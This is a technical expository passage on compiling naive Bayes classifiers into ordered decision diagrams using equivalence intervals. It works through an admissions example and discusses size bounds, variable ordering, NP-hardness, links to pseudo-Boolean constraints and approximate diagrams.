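Suppose an applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time and has a running total of 2.667. If the applicant passed the exam, the total rises by 0.981 to 3.648, and the answer is yes whatever the grades are. This child has the interval [3.390, ∞), which we shift down by 0.981 to get [2.409, ∞). If the applicant failed the exam, the total falls by 0.348 to 2.319, and the answer depends on the grades. That child has the interval [−2.177, 3.390), which we shift up by 0.348 to get [−1.829, 3.738). The intersection of the two shifted intervals is [2.409, 3.738). This is the gap between two neighbouring switching points in the list above, but finding it took only two shifts and one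 intersection.

### The procedure

The algorithm takes the prior log-odds, the weights, the threshold and an order of the features. It keeps n + 1 caches, one for each depth from 0 to n, in which it stores finished nodes together with their intervals. It works as follows:

1. Create the two sinks with their intervals and store them in the cache for depth n.
2. Call the building procedure for depth 0, with the prior log-odds as the running total.
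3. At depth k with running total v, create a node for the next feature and give it the provisional interval (−∞, ∞).
4. For each value of that feature, add the value's weight to v. Search the cache for depth k + 1 for a node whose interval contains the new total. If there is none, call the building procedure for that depth and total.
5. Draw an edge to the node that the search found or the call built. Shift that node's interval by minus the weight, and replace the interval of the current node with its intersection with the shifted one.
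6. After the last value, store the current node in the cache for depth k and return it.

The search runs depth-first, finishing everything below one value before moving to the next. A node's interval is not final until all its children are finished, so this order ensures that every node in a cache has its final interval when the algorithm looks up a total there.

Intervals at the same depth cannot overlap, because a running total that fell in two of them would represent two different decision functions. Each running total therefore matches at most one node. Shih (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers*, describes the lookup as a binary search over the intervals.

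A match guarantees that the existing part of the diagram gives the right answers. Without a match, the new part always represents a new function, so the algorithm never builds two nodes for the same function at the same depth. It produces the smallest layered diagram for the chosen order. Because the diagram is layered, it keeps nodes whose edges all lead to the same child.

Reduction can remove these afterwards. Chan and Darwiche leave this step out of their description but mention that adding it doesn't affect the algorithm's complexity. In most of their experiments, it shrank the diagrams by less than 5%.

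### Compiling the admissions classifier

With the order W, F, E, G, the algorithm creates the ten nodes in the following table, plus the two sinks. The running totals for each node are those of all the partial instances that lead to it.

| Node | Tests | Running totals | Equivalence interval | If present, go to | If absent, go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | −0.847 | [−1.105, 0.032) | 2 | 3 |
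| 2 | F | 1.414 | [1.156, 2.486) | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | F | −3.961 | [−4.410, −3.081) | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | E | 2.667 | [2.409, 3.738) | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | E | 0.434 | [−1.829, 2.409) | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | E | −2.708 | [−3.158, −1.829) | 9 | 10 |
| 7 | E | −4.942 | (−∞, −3.158) | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | G | 3.648 | [3.390, ∞) | yes | yes |
| 9 | G | 2.319, 1.414, 0.085, −1.727 | [−2.177, 3.390) | yes | no |
| 10 | G | −3.056, −3.961, −5.290 | (−∞, −2.177) | no | no |

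If the algorithm always tries "present" first, it starts with nodes 1, 2 and 4 and reaches node 8 with a total of 3.648. Good grades would raise this to 5.825 and poor grades would lower it to 0.258. Both totals are above zero, so both edges lead to "yes", and the interval of node 8 is [3.390, ∞).

The algorithm returns to node 4 and takes the branch for applicants who failed the exam. The new total, 2.319, is outside the interval of node 8, the only node in the cache for that depth, so the algorithm builds node 9. It then moves to node 5, for applicants with work experience who have applied before. The two totals there, 1.414 and 0.085, both lie in the interval of node 9, so the algorithm draws two edges to node 9 without building a new node.

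On the other side of the diagram, node 6 is for first-time applicants without work experience. If they passed the exam, their total is −1.727, which also leads to node 9. If they failed, it is −3.056, which matches neither node 8 nor node 9, so the algorithm builds node 10. For both totals from node 7, the algorithm then finds node 10 in the cache.

Four groups of applicants reach node 9 with very different evidence. Before the grades are known, the probability of admission is .91 for the group with a total of 2.319 and .15 for the group with a total of −1.727. In every group, however, good grades lead to a yes and poor grades to a no. A cache keyed on exact totals would merge none of the eight partial instances at this depth, since all their totals differ.

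The layers from depth 0 to depth 4 contain 1, 2, 4, 3 and 2 nodes, or 12 in all, including the sinks. The algorithm computes only six complete totals, two at each of the three nodes that test G, while the full tree would require 16.

Reduction then deletes four nodes. Both edges of node 8 lead to "yes", and both edges of node 10 lead to "no". Node 5 tests an exam result that makes no difference, and so does node 7 once node 10 is gone. What remains is six decision nodes and two sinks:

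| Node | Tests | If present, go to | If absent, go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | F | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | F | 6 | no |
| 4 | E | yes | 9 |
| 6 | E | 9 | no |
| 9 | G | yes | no |

Four paths lead to "yes". An applicant with work experience can have F and E, or F and G without E, or G without F. An applicant without work experience needs F, E and G. Together these amount to the formula

WG or WFE or FEG,

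where letters written side by side mean that the applicant has all of those features. It is the majority function of three conditions: W, G, and "F and E". This is the same admission rule that the first section found by trying combinations.

### How far the prior can move

The root's interval is the equivalence interval of the whole classifier, so it also shows how wrong the prior can be before any decision changes. Here the interval runs from −1.105 to 0.032 in log-odds, or about .249 to .508 in probability, and the published prior is .30. If the share of applicants in the positive class rose to half and the four features remained as informative as before, no decision would change.

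The margins give the same result. The lowest positive margin is 0.258, for the applicant with everything except good grades, and the highest negative margin is −0.880, for the first-time applicant with good grades and nothing else. These two decisions are the first to change as the prior moves away from .30. The classifier would reject the first applicant with a prior of .24 and accept the second with a prior of .51. If the prior stays at .30, any probability threshold above .2933 and up to .5642 gives the same classifier.

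A similar calculation gives the permitted weights for the first feature in the order. The intervals of the root's children limit the running total after that feature, and subtracting the prior log-odds from those limits gives the range for each weight. For work experience, the weight if present can be anywhere in [2.004, 3.333) and the weight if absent in [−3.563, −2.234). If the false-positive rate stays at .10, the false-negative rate, which is .04 in the published classifier, can therefore lie anywhere between about .026 and .096 without affecting any decision. Finding the ranges for another feature requires compiling the classifier again with that feature first.

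### Building layer by layer

Shih and colleagues give a simpler version of the algorithm. It starts with an empty graph and processes one feature at a time in a step called "expand-then-merge". This step adds the feature below every node of the current layer, then merges the new nodes that correspond to equivalent classifiers. For the merging, they refer to Chan and Darwiche's test, which they describe as "sophisticated, but conceptually simple".

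On the admissions classifier, this version would create eight nodes after the exam and merge them into three, whereas the depth-first version creates only three. Shih and colleagues note that their version has the same worst-case bounds but may be less efficient in practice. Its main advantage is that it is easy to adapt, and they use the same step to compile a more general kind of Bayesian network.

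### Features with several values

The algorithm also works for features with more than two values. A node for a feature with five values has five outgoing edges, and its interval is the intersection of five shifted intervals instead of two. The resulting graph is an ordered decision diagram (ODD), which differs from an OBDD only in how many edges leave each node.

The admissions classifier can serve as an example if we treat F and E as one feature with four values. The weight of each combination is the sum of the two weights:

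| Combination | Weight | Total with W | Total without W |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and E | +2.234 | 3.648 | −1.727 |
| F only | +0.904 | 2.319 | −3.056 |
| E only | 0.000 | 1.414 | −3.961 |
| neither | −1.329 | 0.085 | −5.290 |

The ODD tests W first, then the combined feature, then G. An applicant with work experience gets a yes at once with both F and E; for the other three values of the combined feature, the answer depends on grades. Without work experience, the answer depends on grades if the applicant has both F and E, and is no otherwise. After reduction, the ODD has only four decision nodes. It has the same shape as the majority diagram for x, y and z in the previous section, with W as x, "F and E" as y and G as z. There are fewer nodes, but the two middle ones now have four edges each.

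Classifiers with more than two classes are harder to compile. Chan and Darwiche note that the diagram then needs a sink for each class, which is easy to add, and that each node needs an equivalence region instead of an interval. The region has one dimension fewer than the number of classes, so three classes give regions in a plane. Chan and Darwiche left this extension as future work. Zhang and Darwiche report that the main later algorithm for general Bayesian networks still relied on equivalent sub-classifiers and handled only two classes.

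### The same idea for pseudo-Boolean constraints

Researchers in constraint solving use almost the same method for pseudo-Boolean constraints. A pseudo-Boolean constraint, such as 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₃ ≤ 6, compares a weighted sum of yes-or-no variables with a bound, using integer weights and an integer bound. Such constraints are common in scheduling and hardware verification. One way to pass them to a solver for logical formulas is to build an OBDD for each constraint and translate the OBDD into a formula.

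In *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints*, Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2014) define the interval of a constraint as the set of integer bounds that would leave its solutions unchanged. The sum in the example can be 5 or 7 but never 6, so "at most 5" and "at most 6" have the same solutions, and the interval is [5, 6]. They compute the interval of each node by intersecting the shifted intervals of its children, as Chan and Darwiche do.

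To see how the two are related, we can rewrite the admissions classifier as a constraint of this kind. An applicant with all four features has log-odds of 5.825, and each missing feature takes something away. The answer is yes if the losses do not add up to more than 5.825. In thousandths, this is

5375 W′ + 2234 F′ + 1329 E′ + 5567 G′ ≤ 5825,

where W′ is 1 if work experience is missing and 0 if it is not, and likewise for the other features. The largest loss that an applicant can afford is 5,567, for missing grades alone. The smallest that is too much is 6,704, for missing both work experience and the exam. The interval of the constraint is therefore [5567, 6703]. The affordable loss is 258 below the actual bound and the unaffordable one is 879 above it. Apart from rounding, these are the distances of the two margins from the threshold.

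Very different numbers can describe the same constraint. For example, Abío and colleagues show that 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 5 and 30001x₁ + 19999x₂ + 39998x₃ ≤ 50007 have the same solutions, so they have the same reduced diagram for a given variable order. The admissions classifier's constraint can also be written with small numbers, as 2W′ + F′ + E′ + 2G′ ≤ 2. Equivalently, the university gives two points each for work experience and good grades, gives one point each for being a first-time applicant and passing the exam, and admits everyone with at least four points.

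Chan and Darwiche add up evidence on the way down, while Abío and colleagues track how much of the bound is left. Chan and Darwiche also need half-open intervals because log-odds are real-valued, whereas closed intervals are enough for integers. The more important difference is that Abío and colleagues reduce the diagram while building it. They start by caching an always-true and an always-false entry for every depth, so the search stops as soon as the remaining variables cannot change the answer. They also create no node if both its children would be the same. On the admissions classifier, their method would produce the six decision nodes without first building the other four.

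Their comparison with earlier methods for constraints shows why the intervals are useful. Bailleux, Boufkhad and Roussel proposed a construction in 2006 that merges two nodes only if the same bound remains at both. In one example, ten variables with weight 2 are left, and the remaining bound is 5 on one path and 4 on another. The two constraints are equivalent because the sum is always even, but the construction builds a separate subgraph for each. Eén and Sörensson, also in 2006, built an unreduced diagram first and then reduced it. This gives the right result, but the first step can take exponential time even if the final diagram is small.

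The idea seems to have come up more than once. Abío and colleagues mention that Mayer-Eichberger described a very similar algorithm in 2008, five years after Chan and Darwiche's paper. Behle, in *On Threshold BDDs and the Optimal Variable Ordering Problem*, also presents an algorithm for linear constraints whose running time depends on the size of the diagram it produces. The many names for these functions may have kept the research communities apart. Abío and colleagues suspect that this is why their own community had not known about a 1994 result on the size of such diagrams.

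Later work on constraints extended the intervals to variables with several values, much as ODDs allow features with several values. *Encoding Linear Constraints into SAT* (2020) does this for integer variables. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) uses nodes that each test a group of yes-or-no variables, with one edge for each variable that could be true and one for the case where all are false.

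The integer version has also been applied to classifiers. A neuron that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold decides in the same way as a naive Bayes classifier. Darwiche describes a variant of the 2003 algorithm that compiles such neurons one by one, after scaling their weights and truncating them to integers. The compiled neurons then form a logical circuit for the whole network, and this made it possible to compile networks with hundreds of inputs.

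## How large the diagram becomes

The admissions classifier compiles into 12 nodes, while a full decision tree for it has 31, including the leaves. The gap widens quickly as features are added. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion instances, but the diagram never has more than 98,317 nodes. But this limit doubles with every two additional features, and some classifiers come close to it.

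### The upper bound

Suppose the algorithm has read k of the n features. There are 2ᵏ ways to set them, so there can be at most 2ᵏ nodes at this depth. The unread features impose another limit. Their 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ settings give at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ switching points, which leave at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 gaps, and each gap needs only one node. Chan and Darwiche combine the two limits:

nodes at depth k ≤ min(2ᵏ, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1).

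The layers can therefore double in size until the middle of the diagram, and after that they have to shrink. For even n, the depths from 0 to n/2 contribute at most 2 × 2^(n/2) − 1 nodes, and the remaining depths at most 2^(n/2) − 1 + n/2. The total is

3 × 2^(n/2) + n/2 − 2.

For n = 4 the upper bound is 12 nodes, which the admissions classifier reaches in the order W, F, E, G. For n = 50 it is about 100 million, and Chan and Darwiche concluded that compiling classifiers with up to 50 features was practical. If the features have up to b values each, the size grows at most as b^(n/2) and the running time at most as n · b^(n/2).

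Naive Bayes classifiers differ from arbitrary Boolean functions in the limit set by the unread features. An arbitrary function can leave any of 2^(2ⁿ⁻ᵏ) subfunctions of the unread variables, so many that this limit restricts only the last few layers. The subfunctions left by a naive Bayes classifier can differ only in the running total. With the three pregnancy tests, for example, changing the prior can produce at most 9 different classifiers, although there are 256 Boolean functions of three variables.

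Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima (1994), in *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions*, had already found the same limits by comparing neighbouring layers. If the nodes of one layer are ordered by increasing running total, then from one node to the next, each of the two children either stays the same or moves up in the layer below. At least one child must move, because two nodes with the same children would be the same node. If the layer below has m nodes, each child can move up at most m − 1 times, so the layer has at most 2m − 1 nodes. The limits, starting at the two sinks and going up, are therefore 2, 3, 5, 9 and so on, which is 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1.

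### Measured sizes

Chan and Darwiche tested the algorithm on 100 random classifiers at each of five feature counts. They drew probabilities uniformly at random, converted them to priors and weights, and used a probability threshold of .50. The table gives the average number of nodes. "Random" refers to 100 random feature orders. The last two columns are for orders sorted by evidential impact, the absolute difference between a feature's two weights.

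| Features | Upper bound | Random | Descending impact | Ascending impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 64 | 56 | 51 |
| 15 | 518 | 347 | 270 | 263 |
| 20 | 3,080 | 2,032 | 1,541 | 1,531 |
| 25 | 16,395 | 11,968 | 8,753 | 8,740 |
| 30 | 98,317 | 66,160 | 50,116 | 50,100 |

Diagrams built with random feature orders have about two-thirds as many nodes as the bound allows, and those built with sorted orders have about half. These savings are constant factors, so they do not slow the growth. From 20 to 30 features, the bound grows by a factor of 32 and the node count in the ascending column by a factor of 33. On this evidence, a classifier with random weights and 60 features would need a diagram with more than a billion nodes.

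Classifiers learned from real data did better. Chan and Darwiche trained seven of them on datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, many with features that have more than two values. They compiled each one in 100 random orders and the two sorted ones, and reported the smallest diagram:

| Dataset | Features | Instances | Upper bound | Smallest diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
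| tic-tac-toe | 9 | 19,683 | 247 | 58 |
| votes | 16 | 65,536 | 774 | 396 |
| spect | 22 | 4 × 10⁶ | 6,153 | 609 |
| breast-cancer-w | 9 | 10⁹ | 21,117 | 4,405 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 46,794 | 9,644 |
| kr-vs-kp | 36 | 10¹¹ | 917,488 | 59,905 |
| mushroom | 22 | 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ | 43,638 |

The diagram for the votes classifier, which predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, is about half the size of the bound, as with the random classifiers. The diagram for the mushroom classifier is less than 1/2000 of the bound. Chan and Darwiche attribute such reductions to conditional probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are common in these classifiers. A probability of 0 makes a feature value's weight infinite, so that value usually determines the decision alone. The diagrams may therefore be closer to the bound when the probabilities are estimated by a method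 such as Laplace's, which never gives zero.

The choice of order had a modest effect on size. For each of the seven classifiers, the largest diagram was at most about twice the size of the smallest. Building a diagram of about 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds on 2003 computers. Shih and colleagues later compiled their own votes classifier into a diagram of 630 nodes, also within the bound of 774.

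*A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2022) reports average diagram sizes for another set of synthetic naive Bayes classifiers: 9 nodes for 5 features, 42 for 10, 370 for 16, 1,020 for 20, 2,546 for 22 and 8,626 for 25. Each average covers only 4 to 10 classifiers, but all are between a third and slightly more than half of the bound, much like the 2003 results.

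Boumazouza and colleagues then turned each diagram into a logical formula with one clause for every path to "no". For 25 features, the formulas had 684,847 clauses on average, and producing one took about 91 hours. Listing each path separately loses the node sharing that keeps a diagram small.

### Functions that need large diagrams

For a fixed variable order, no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth, because each function has only one reduced diagram and some linear threshold functions have exponentially large ones. Every linear threshold function is the decision function of some naive Bayes classifier, so some naive Bayes classifiers also have exponentially large diagrams.

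Hosaka and colleagues prove this with an example. Let n be even and let m = n/2. Two features have weight 1, two have weight 2, two have weight 4, and so on up to 2^(m−1). The threshold is half the sum of all weights, or 2^m − 1. Suppose the order puts one feature of each weight first, then the other feature of each weight.

Halfway through, the running total can be any whole number from 0 to 2ᵐ − 1, and each total comes from exactly one setting of the features read so far. Any two of these totals need different nodes. If each remaining feature is set to the opposite of its partner in the setting that gives the larger total, every weight counts exactly once, so the sum is 2ᵐ − 1 and the answer is yes. With the same remaining values, the smaller total leads to a sum below 2ᵐ − 1, and the answer is no. With 30 features, the middle layer therefore has 32,768 nodes, the most that the upper bound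 allows.

This function needs a large diagram only if the features are in a bad order. If each feature comes directly before its partner, and the pairs with the smallest weights come first, no layer needs more than three nodes. The function in effect compares two binary numbers, and a diagram that starts from the lowest digit only has to record which number is larger so far.

Hosaka and colleagues therefore constructed another function, which needs a large diagram in every feature order. It has k² features, for an even k, arranged in a grid of k rows and k columns. The feature in row i and column j has the weight 2^(i−1) + 2^(j+k−1). In binary, this weight has a single 1 among its lower k digits, which identifies the row, and a single 1 among its upper k digits, which identifies the column. The threshold is again half the sum of all weights. The weights of the present features add up to exactly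 this threshold whenever half the features in every row and half in every column are present.

The proof works for any order:

1. Read features until they come from k/2 different rows or k/2 different columns. Suppose the rows get there first; the other case is symmetrical.
2. Pick one of the features already read from each of these rows, and set all the other features already read to 0. The picked features have 2^(k/2) settings. All of these give different totals, because they differ in the row digits.
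3. Everything read so far lies in a block of k/2 rows and k/2 columns, which we can move to one corner of the grid by rearranging rows and columns. Fill the unread places in the block with zeros. Copy the block into the opposite corner, and put copies with zeros and ones swapped into the other two corners. Now every row and every column contains exactly k/2 ones, so the total equals the threshold.
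4. As before, the values that bring one total exactly to the threshold leave any smaller total below it. The 2^(k/2) settings therefore lead to 2^(k/2) different nodes.

With n = k² features, some layer has at least 2^(√n/2) nodes whatever the feature order. Some naive Bayes classifiers therefore have no diagram of polynomial size, but the bound is very weak at realistic sizes. It is 32 nodes for 100 features and reaches a million only at 1,600 features.

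Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima (1997), in *Size and variable ordering of OBDDs representing threshold functions*, came much closer to the upper bound. They proved that some threshold functions need a diagram of size at least proportional to

n × 2^(c·n^(1−ε))

in every order, where c is a constant and ε is a small positive number. The number of features now appears in the exponent with a power close to 1, where Hosaka and colleagues had a square root. Later work found an asymptotically optimal bound for one particular threshold function, meaning that its smallest possible size is known up to a constant factor. It also proved an exponential lower bound for a more general kind of diagram than the OBDD.

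Even the more compact forms in the knowledge compilation map can grow exponentially. *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (2021) gives a class of weighted-sum constraints that need exponential size even as DNNF circuits, the least restricted of the forms compared earlier.

### What makes a good order

The admissions classifier shows on a small scale how the order affects size. The decision depends on F and E only through whether the applicant has both. In the order W, F, E, G, these two features are in the middle, and the diagram has to test them separately for applicants with and without work experience. Sorting by evidential impact puts them at one end:

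| Order | Nodes per layer | Total, layered | Decision nodes after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, F, E, G | 1, 2, 4, 3, 2 | 12 | 6 |
| E, F, W, G (ascending) | 1, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 10 | 5 |
| G, W, F, E (descending) | 1, 2, 3, 3, 2 | 11 | 5 |

The ascending and descending orders are almost equally good here, as they were in the 2003 experiments, even though one reads the most important features first and the other reads them last. This is because reversing the order changes the size of the diagram for a threshold function of n variables by at most n − 1 nodes. The theorem comes from *Variable Ordering and the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Takenaga, Kaneda and Yajima, 1996) and is about layered diagrams, the form that Chan and Darwiche's algorithm builds.

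Reversing the order of the n features changes the number of nodes by at most n − 1. To see why, split the order into two groups of features, A followed by B. On a number line, mark every possible total from A in red and every switching point that B creates in blue. Red marks with no blue mark between them belong to the same node, so the number of nodes at this depth is the number of unbroken runs of red marks. When the order is reversed, B comes first, and the number of nodes at the split is the number of runs of blue marks. Red and blue runs alternate along the line, so their numbers differ by at most one. There are n − 1 places to split the order, not counting the two ends, where the number of nodes is the same in both directions.

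Chan and Darwiche's two sorted orders are exact reversals of each other, so the theorem applies directly to their results:

| Features | Descending minus ascending | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 15 | 7 | 14 |
| 20 | 10 | 19 |
| 25 | 13 | 24 |
| 30 | 16 | 29 |

The near-equality is therefore not evidence about evidential impact, since any order and its reverse would give node counts just as close. The theorem does not explain why both sorted orders need about a quarter fewer nodes than random ones for most of these sizes.

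Takenaga, Kaneda and Yajima also show that the ascending order is never worse than the descending one if all weights are positive and the threshold is exactly half their sum. Random classifiers satisfy this condition only roughly, but the result may well explain why the ascending order does slightly better in every row.

Sorting variables by impact does not always keep the diagram small. Hosaka and colleagues found a threshold function that has a diagram of polynomial size in a good order but needs exponential size in descending order. By the reversal theorem, it also needs exponential size in ascending order. Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima showed that every rule based only on the ranking of the weights gives a diagram of exponential size for some threshold function whose best order gives one of polynomial size. A reliable method would also need to use the values of the weights.

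A program can also improve an order by moving one variable at a time. For Boolean functions in general, moving a variable further down the order can square the size of the diagram. For threshold functions, Takenaga, Kaneda and Yajima prove that moving a variable up or down at most doubles the size, though several bad moves in a row can increase it much more. Finding the best order is also easier when the weights take only a few different values, because a polynomial-time algorithm can find it for any fixed number of different weights. The point system for admissions, for example, has only two different weights.

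### Why compilation is NP-hard

Shih and colleagues prove that compiling a naive Bayes classifier into a decision diagram is NP-hard. Their proof is a reduction from number partitioning, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same sum.

The numbers a₁, …, aₙ can be turned into a naive Bayes classifier with a prior of .50 and a threshold of .50. If the false-positive and false-negative rates of feature i are both 1 / (1 + e^aᵢ), the feature has weight aᵢ when it is present and −aᵢ when it is absent. The log-odds of an instance are the sum of the numbers whose features are present minus the sum of the others. They are zero exactly when the instance splits the list into two parts with equal sums.

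Now pair each instance with its opposite, in which every feature has the other value. Their log-odds differ only in sign. If no equal division exists, one instance in each pair is positive and the other negative, so exactly half of all instances get a yes. If an equal division exists, both instances of that pair lie exactly on the threshold and both get a yes, which makes more than half. (Shih and colleagues require the log-odds to exceed the threshold in their proof, so an equal division leaves fewer than half.)

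For the numbers 5, 1 and 2, the eight log-odds are 8, 6, 4, 2, −2, −4, −6 and −8. Four reach the threshold of 0 and none equals it, so the numbers cannot be divided into two groups with equal sums. For 3, 1 and 2, the log-odds are 6, 4, 2, 0, 0, −2, −4 and −6. Five reach the threshold, and the two zeros correspond to the division into 3 and 1 + 2.

Counting the positive instances takes one pass over an OBDD, so a polynomial-time compiler would solve number partitioning in polynomial time.

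This hardness result is evidence against a fast compiler only if P is different from NP, which nobody has proved. The size bounds of Hosaka and colleagues don't depend on that assumption. Writing down a diagram takes at least one step per node, so compiling some classifiers into an OBDD takes more than polynomial time even if P equals NP. The hardness proof, however, uses the diagram only for counting, so it applies to any form that allows counting in polynomial time, whether or not anyone has proved a lower bound on its size.

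Abío and colleagues connect the two kinds of result with a short proof that, if NP differs from coNP, some weighted-sum constraints have no OBDD of polynomial size in any variable order. The proof relates the OBDD's size to the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the given numbers add up to a target.

A good variable order could serve as a short proof that no subset adds up to K. If none does, the constraints "at most K" and "at most K − 1" have the same solutions. Anyone given an order with a small diagram could build the diagram quickly and confirm this from the interval at its root. If every constraint had such an order, every negative answer to subset sum would have a proof that is quick to check, and NP would equal coNP. This argument is simpler than the construction with the grid, but it assumes that NP and coNP differ, which is unproved, and it does not produce a specific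 function with no small diagram.

### Small integer weights

The difficult examples all use large weights. In the grid with 1,600 features, for instance, the weights are up to 80 bits long. If the weights are small integers, many settings of the features lead to the same running total, so the diagram stays small.

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives a theorem that bounds the size of the diagram when the weights and the threshold are integers. If W is the sum of their absolute values, a classifier with n features has an OBDD with at most a constant times nW nodes, and compiling it takes time proportional to nW. The construction uses a table with one row for each feature and one column for each possible running total. Each cell becomes a node, with edges to the two cells in the next row that correspond to the two values of the feature.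 The bound holds for any order of the features.

In the point system for admissions, the running total is always between 0 and 6, so no layer can have more than seven nodes. The reduction is much larger with many features. If 256 features have integer weights from 1 to 99, the running total can take at most 25,345 values, so the whole diagram has at most about 6.5 million nodes, compared with a general upper bound of about 10³⁹.

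Such an algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial because its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in their number of digits. Each additional decimal digit in the weights makes W about ten times larger. The algorithm is consistent with the hardness result because number partitioning is also easy when the numbers are small.

A constraint with large weights can still have a small diagram. Abío and colleagues prove that a constraint whose weights are all powers of two has an OBDD of polynomial size. Suppose the order runs from the smallest weight to the largest, and all weights below 1,024 have been read. Every remaining weight is a multiple of 1,024, so all that matters about the running total is how many multiples of 1,024 it has passed, counted from a fixed offset set by the threshold. With n features, the diagram has to distinguish at most about n cases at each depth.

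One way to handle arbitrary integer weights is to split them into powers of two. For example, a feature with weight 5 becomes two features with weights 4 and 1 that always have the same value. Abío and colleagues use this to turn every constraint into a logical formula of polynomial size. Their solver ensures that the copies of a feature agree, but a diagram that tests the copies at different points has some paths that require the feature to be both present and absent. The method therefore works for constraint solving but does not produce an OBDD of the original classifier that can be used to count instances.

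The weights of a real classifier are rarely integers, so Shi and colleagues scale and truncate them. They tested this on a single neuron that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 inputs. Over ten training runs, the neuron correctly classified an average of 98.6% of the test images with two digits of precision and about 97.8% with one. The size of the diagram grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and with five, all ten compilations ran out of memory. The results were similar for all 45 pairs of handwritten digits.

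The diagram is then exact for the neuron with the shortened weights, whose decision function may differ from the original's. High accuracy on test images does not show that the two neurons agree on most of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images, nearly all of which look like random noise. Chubarian and colleagues instead build an approximate diagram of polynomial size, with a guaranteed limit on how often it is wrong.

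## Approximate diagrams and Bayesian networks with more structure

Because some naive Bayes classifiers have only exponentially large diagrams, any exact compiler will run out of time or memory on some of the larger classifiers. An approximate diagram can stay small by giving the wrong answer on a few instances. Whether those errors count as few depends on how likely each instance is. Even a very rare error can make a general statement about the classifier false.

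### A two-node diagram for admissions

The admissions classifier accepts applicants with WG, WFE or FEG. Keeping only WG shrinks the reduced diagram from six decision nodes to two. The smaller diagram is wrong on two instances. It wrongly rejects the applicant who lacks only work experience and the one who lacks only good grades.

If all 16 instances are equally likely, the error rate is 2/16, or 12.5%. But the model itself contains an estimate of how common each instance is. To draw an instance from its input distribution, we first draw a class according to the prior and then draw each feature according to the conditional probabilities for that class. For the applicant without work experience, the positive class contributes .30 × .04 × .70 × .40 × .97 and the negative class .70 × .90 × .20 × .15 × .11. The other applicant's probability has the same form:

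| Wrongly rejected | From the positive class | From the negative class | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, E, G without W | .00326 | .00208 | .00534 |
| W, F, E without G | .00242 | .00187 | .00429 |

The error rate under the input distribution is therefore about 0.96%, a thirteenth of the first figure. The two instances are rare because work experience and good grades usually occur together. About 80% of applicants with work experience have good grades, compared with 13% of those without. The two features are independent within each class, but both are common in the positive class and rare in the negative one, so they are strongly related among all applicants.

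Among first-time applicants who passed the exam (10.5% of all applicants), the error rate of "W and G" changes again, to 9.2%. An error rate therefore means little without the distribution it was computed over.

Chubarian and Turán defend approximation because learned models are only approximately correct anyway. The example supports them as far as prediction is concerned. If the model's probabilities are right, the exact classifier classifies 97.3% of applicants correctly, and "W and G" classifies 97.2% correctly. The loss is small because both instances are close to the threshold. But "W and G" is misleading as a description of the classifier. It wrongly implies that the exam and first-time status never matter, and that nobody can get in without work experience.

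Some conclusions carry over to the original classifier. The probability of a yes is 28.7% for the approximation and 29.7% for the classifier, a difference no larger than the error rate. The number of positive instances is much less accurate, at four instead of six. A single error, however improbable, can make a statement about all instances false, unless we know the direction of the errors. "W and G" never admits anyone the classifier would reject, so we can conclude that work experience and good grades are always enough, but not that they are necessary.

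### Merging nodes that are nearly equivalent

Chan and Darwiche's algorithm merges two partial instances only if both lead to the same decision for every setting of the remaining features. Chubarian and Turán also merge them if the decisions are almost always the same. Their scheme covers more general Bayesian networks, of which naive Bayes is the simplest case.

Each node is labeled with the sum of the evidence so far. Its acceptance probability is the probability that the remaining features, drawn from the chosen distribution, will lead to a yes. Any setting of the remaining features that brings one sum up to the threshold also brings every higher sum to or above it. If the features are independent, the acceptance probability therefore never falls as the sum rises.

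This ordering also lets us measure how often two nodes in the same layer disagree. If their acceptance probabilities are .50 and .51, every continuation that leads to a yes from the first also leads to a yes from the second, so they disagree on exactly 1% of continuations. For arbitrary Boolean functions, the difference in acceptance probabilities may not equal the disagreement. For example, the subfunctions "z" and "not z" can both have an acceptance probability of .50 but disagree on every instance.

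The algorithm chooses a small tolerance δ and works from the last layer up to the root. In each layer it does the following:

1. Keep a limited number of sums, called distinguished nodes. Choose them so that moving from any dropped sum to the next kept sum above it multiplies the acceptance probability by at most 1 + δ.
2. Redirect every edge that would lead to a dropped sum to the next kept sum above it.
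3. Use the redirected edges to compute acceptance probabilities in the layer above.

The point system for admissions, with two points each for W and G, one each for F and E, and four needed for a yes, gives a small illustration. Let all instances be equally likely. After W and F, there are four possible totals:

| Points so far | Features so far | What the applicant still needs | Acceptance probability |
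|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | W and F | E or G | 3/4 |
| 2 | W only | G | 1/2 |
| 1 | F only | E and G | 1/4 |
| 0 | neither | cannot reach four points | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.6, we may drop the total of 2 and send its applicants to the node for 3, because 3/4 is less than 1.6 × 1/2. First-time status then no longer matters for applicants with work experience. The new diagram admits anyone who has W and at least one of E and G, and anyone who has F, E and G. It accepts seven instances instead of six, adding the applicant who has only work experience and a passed exam.

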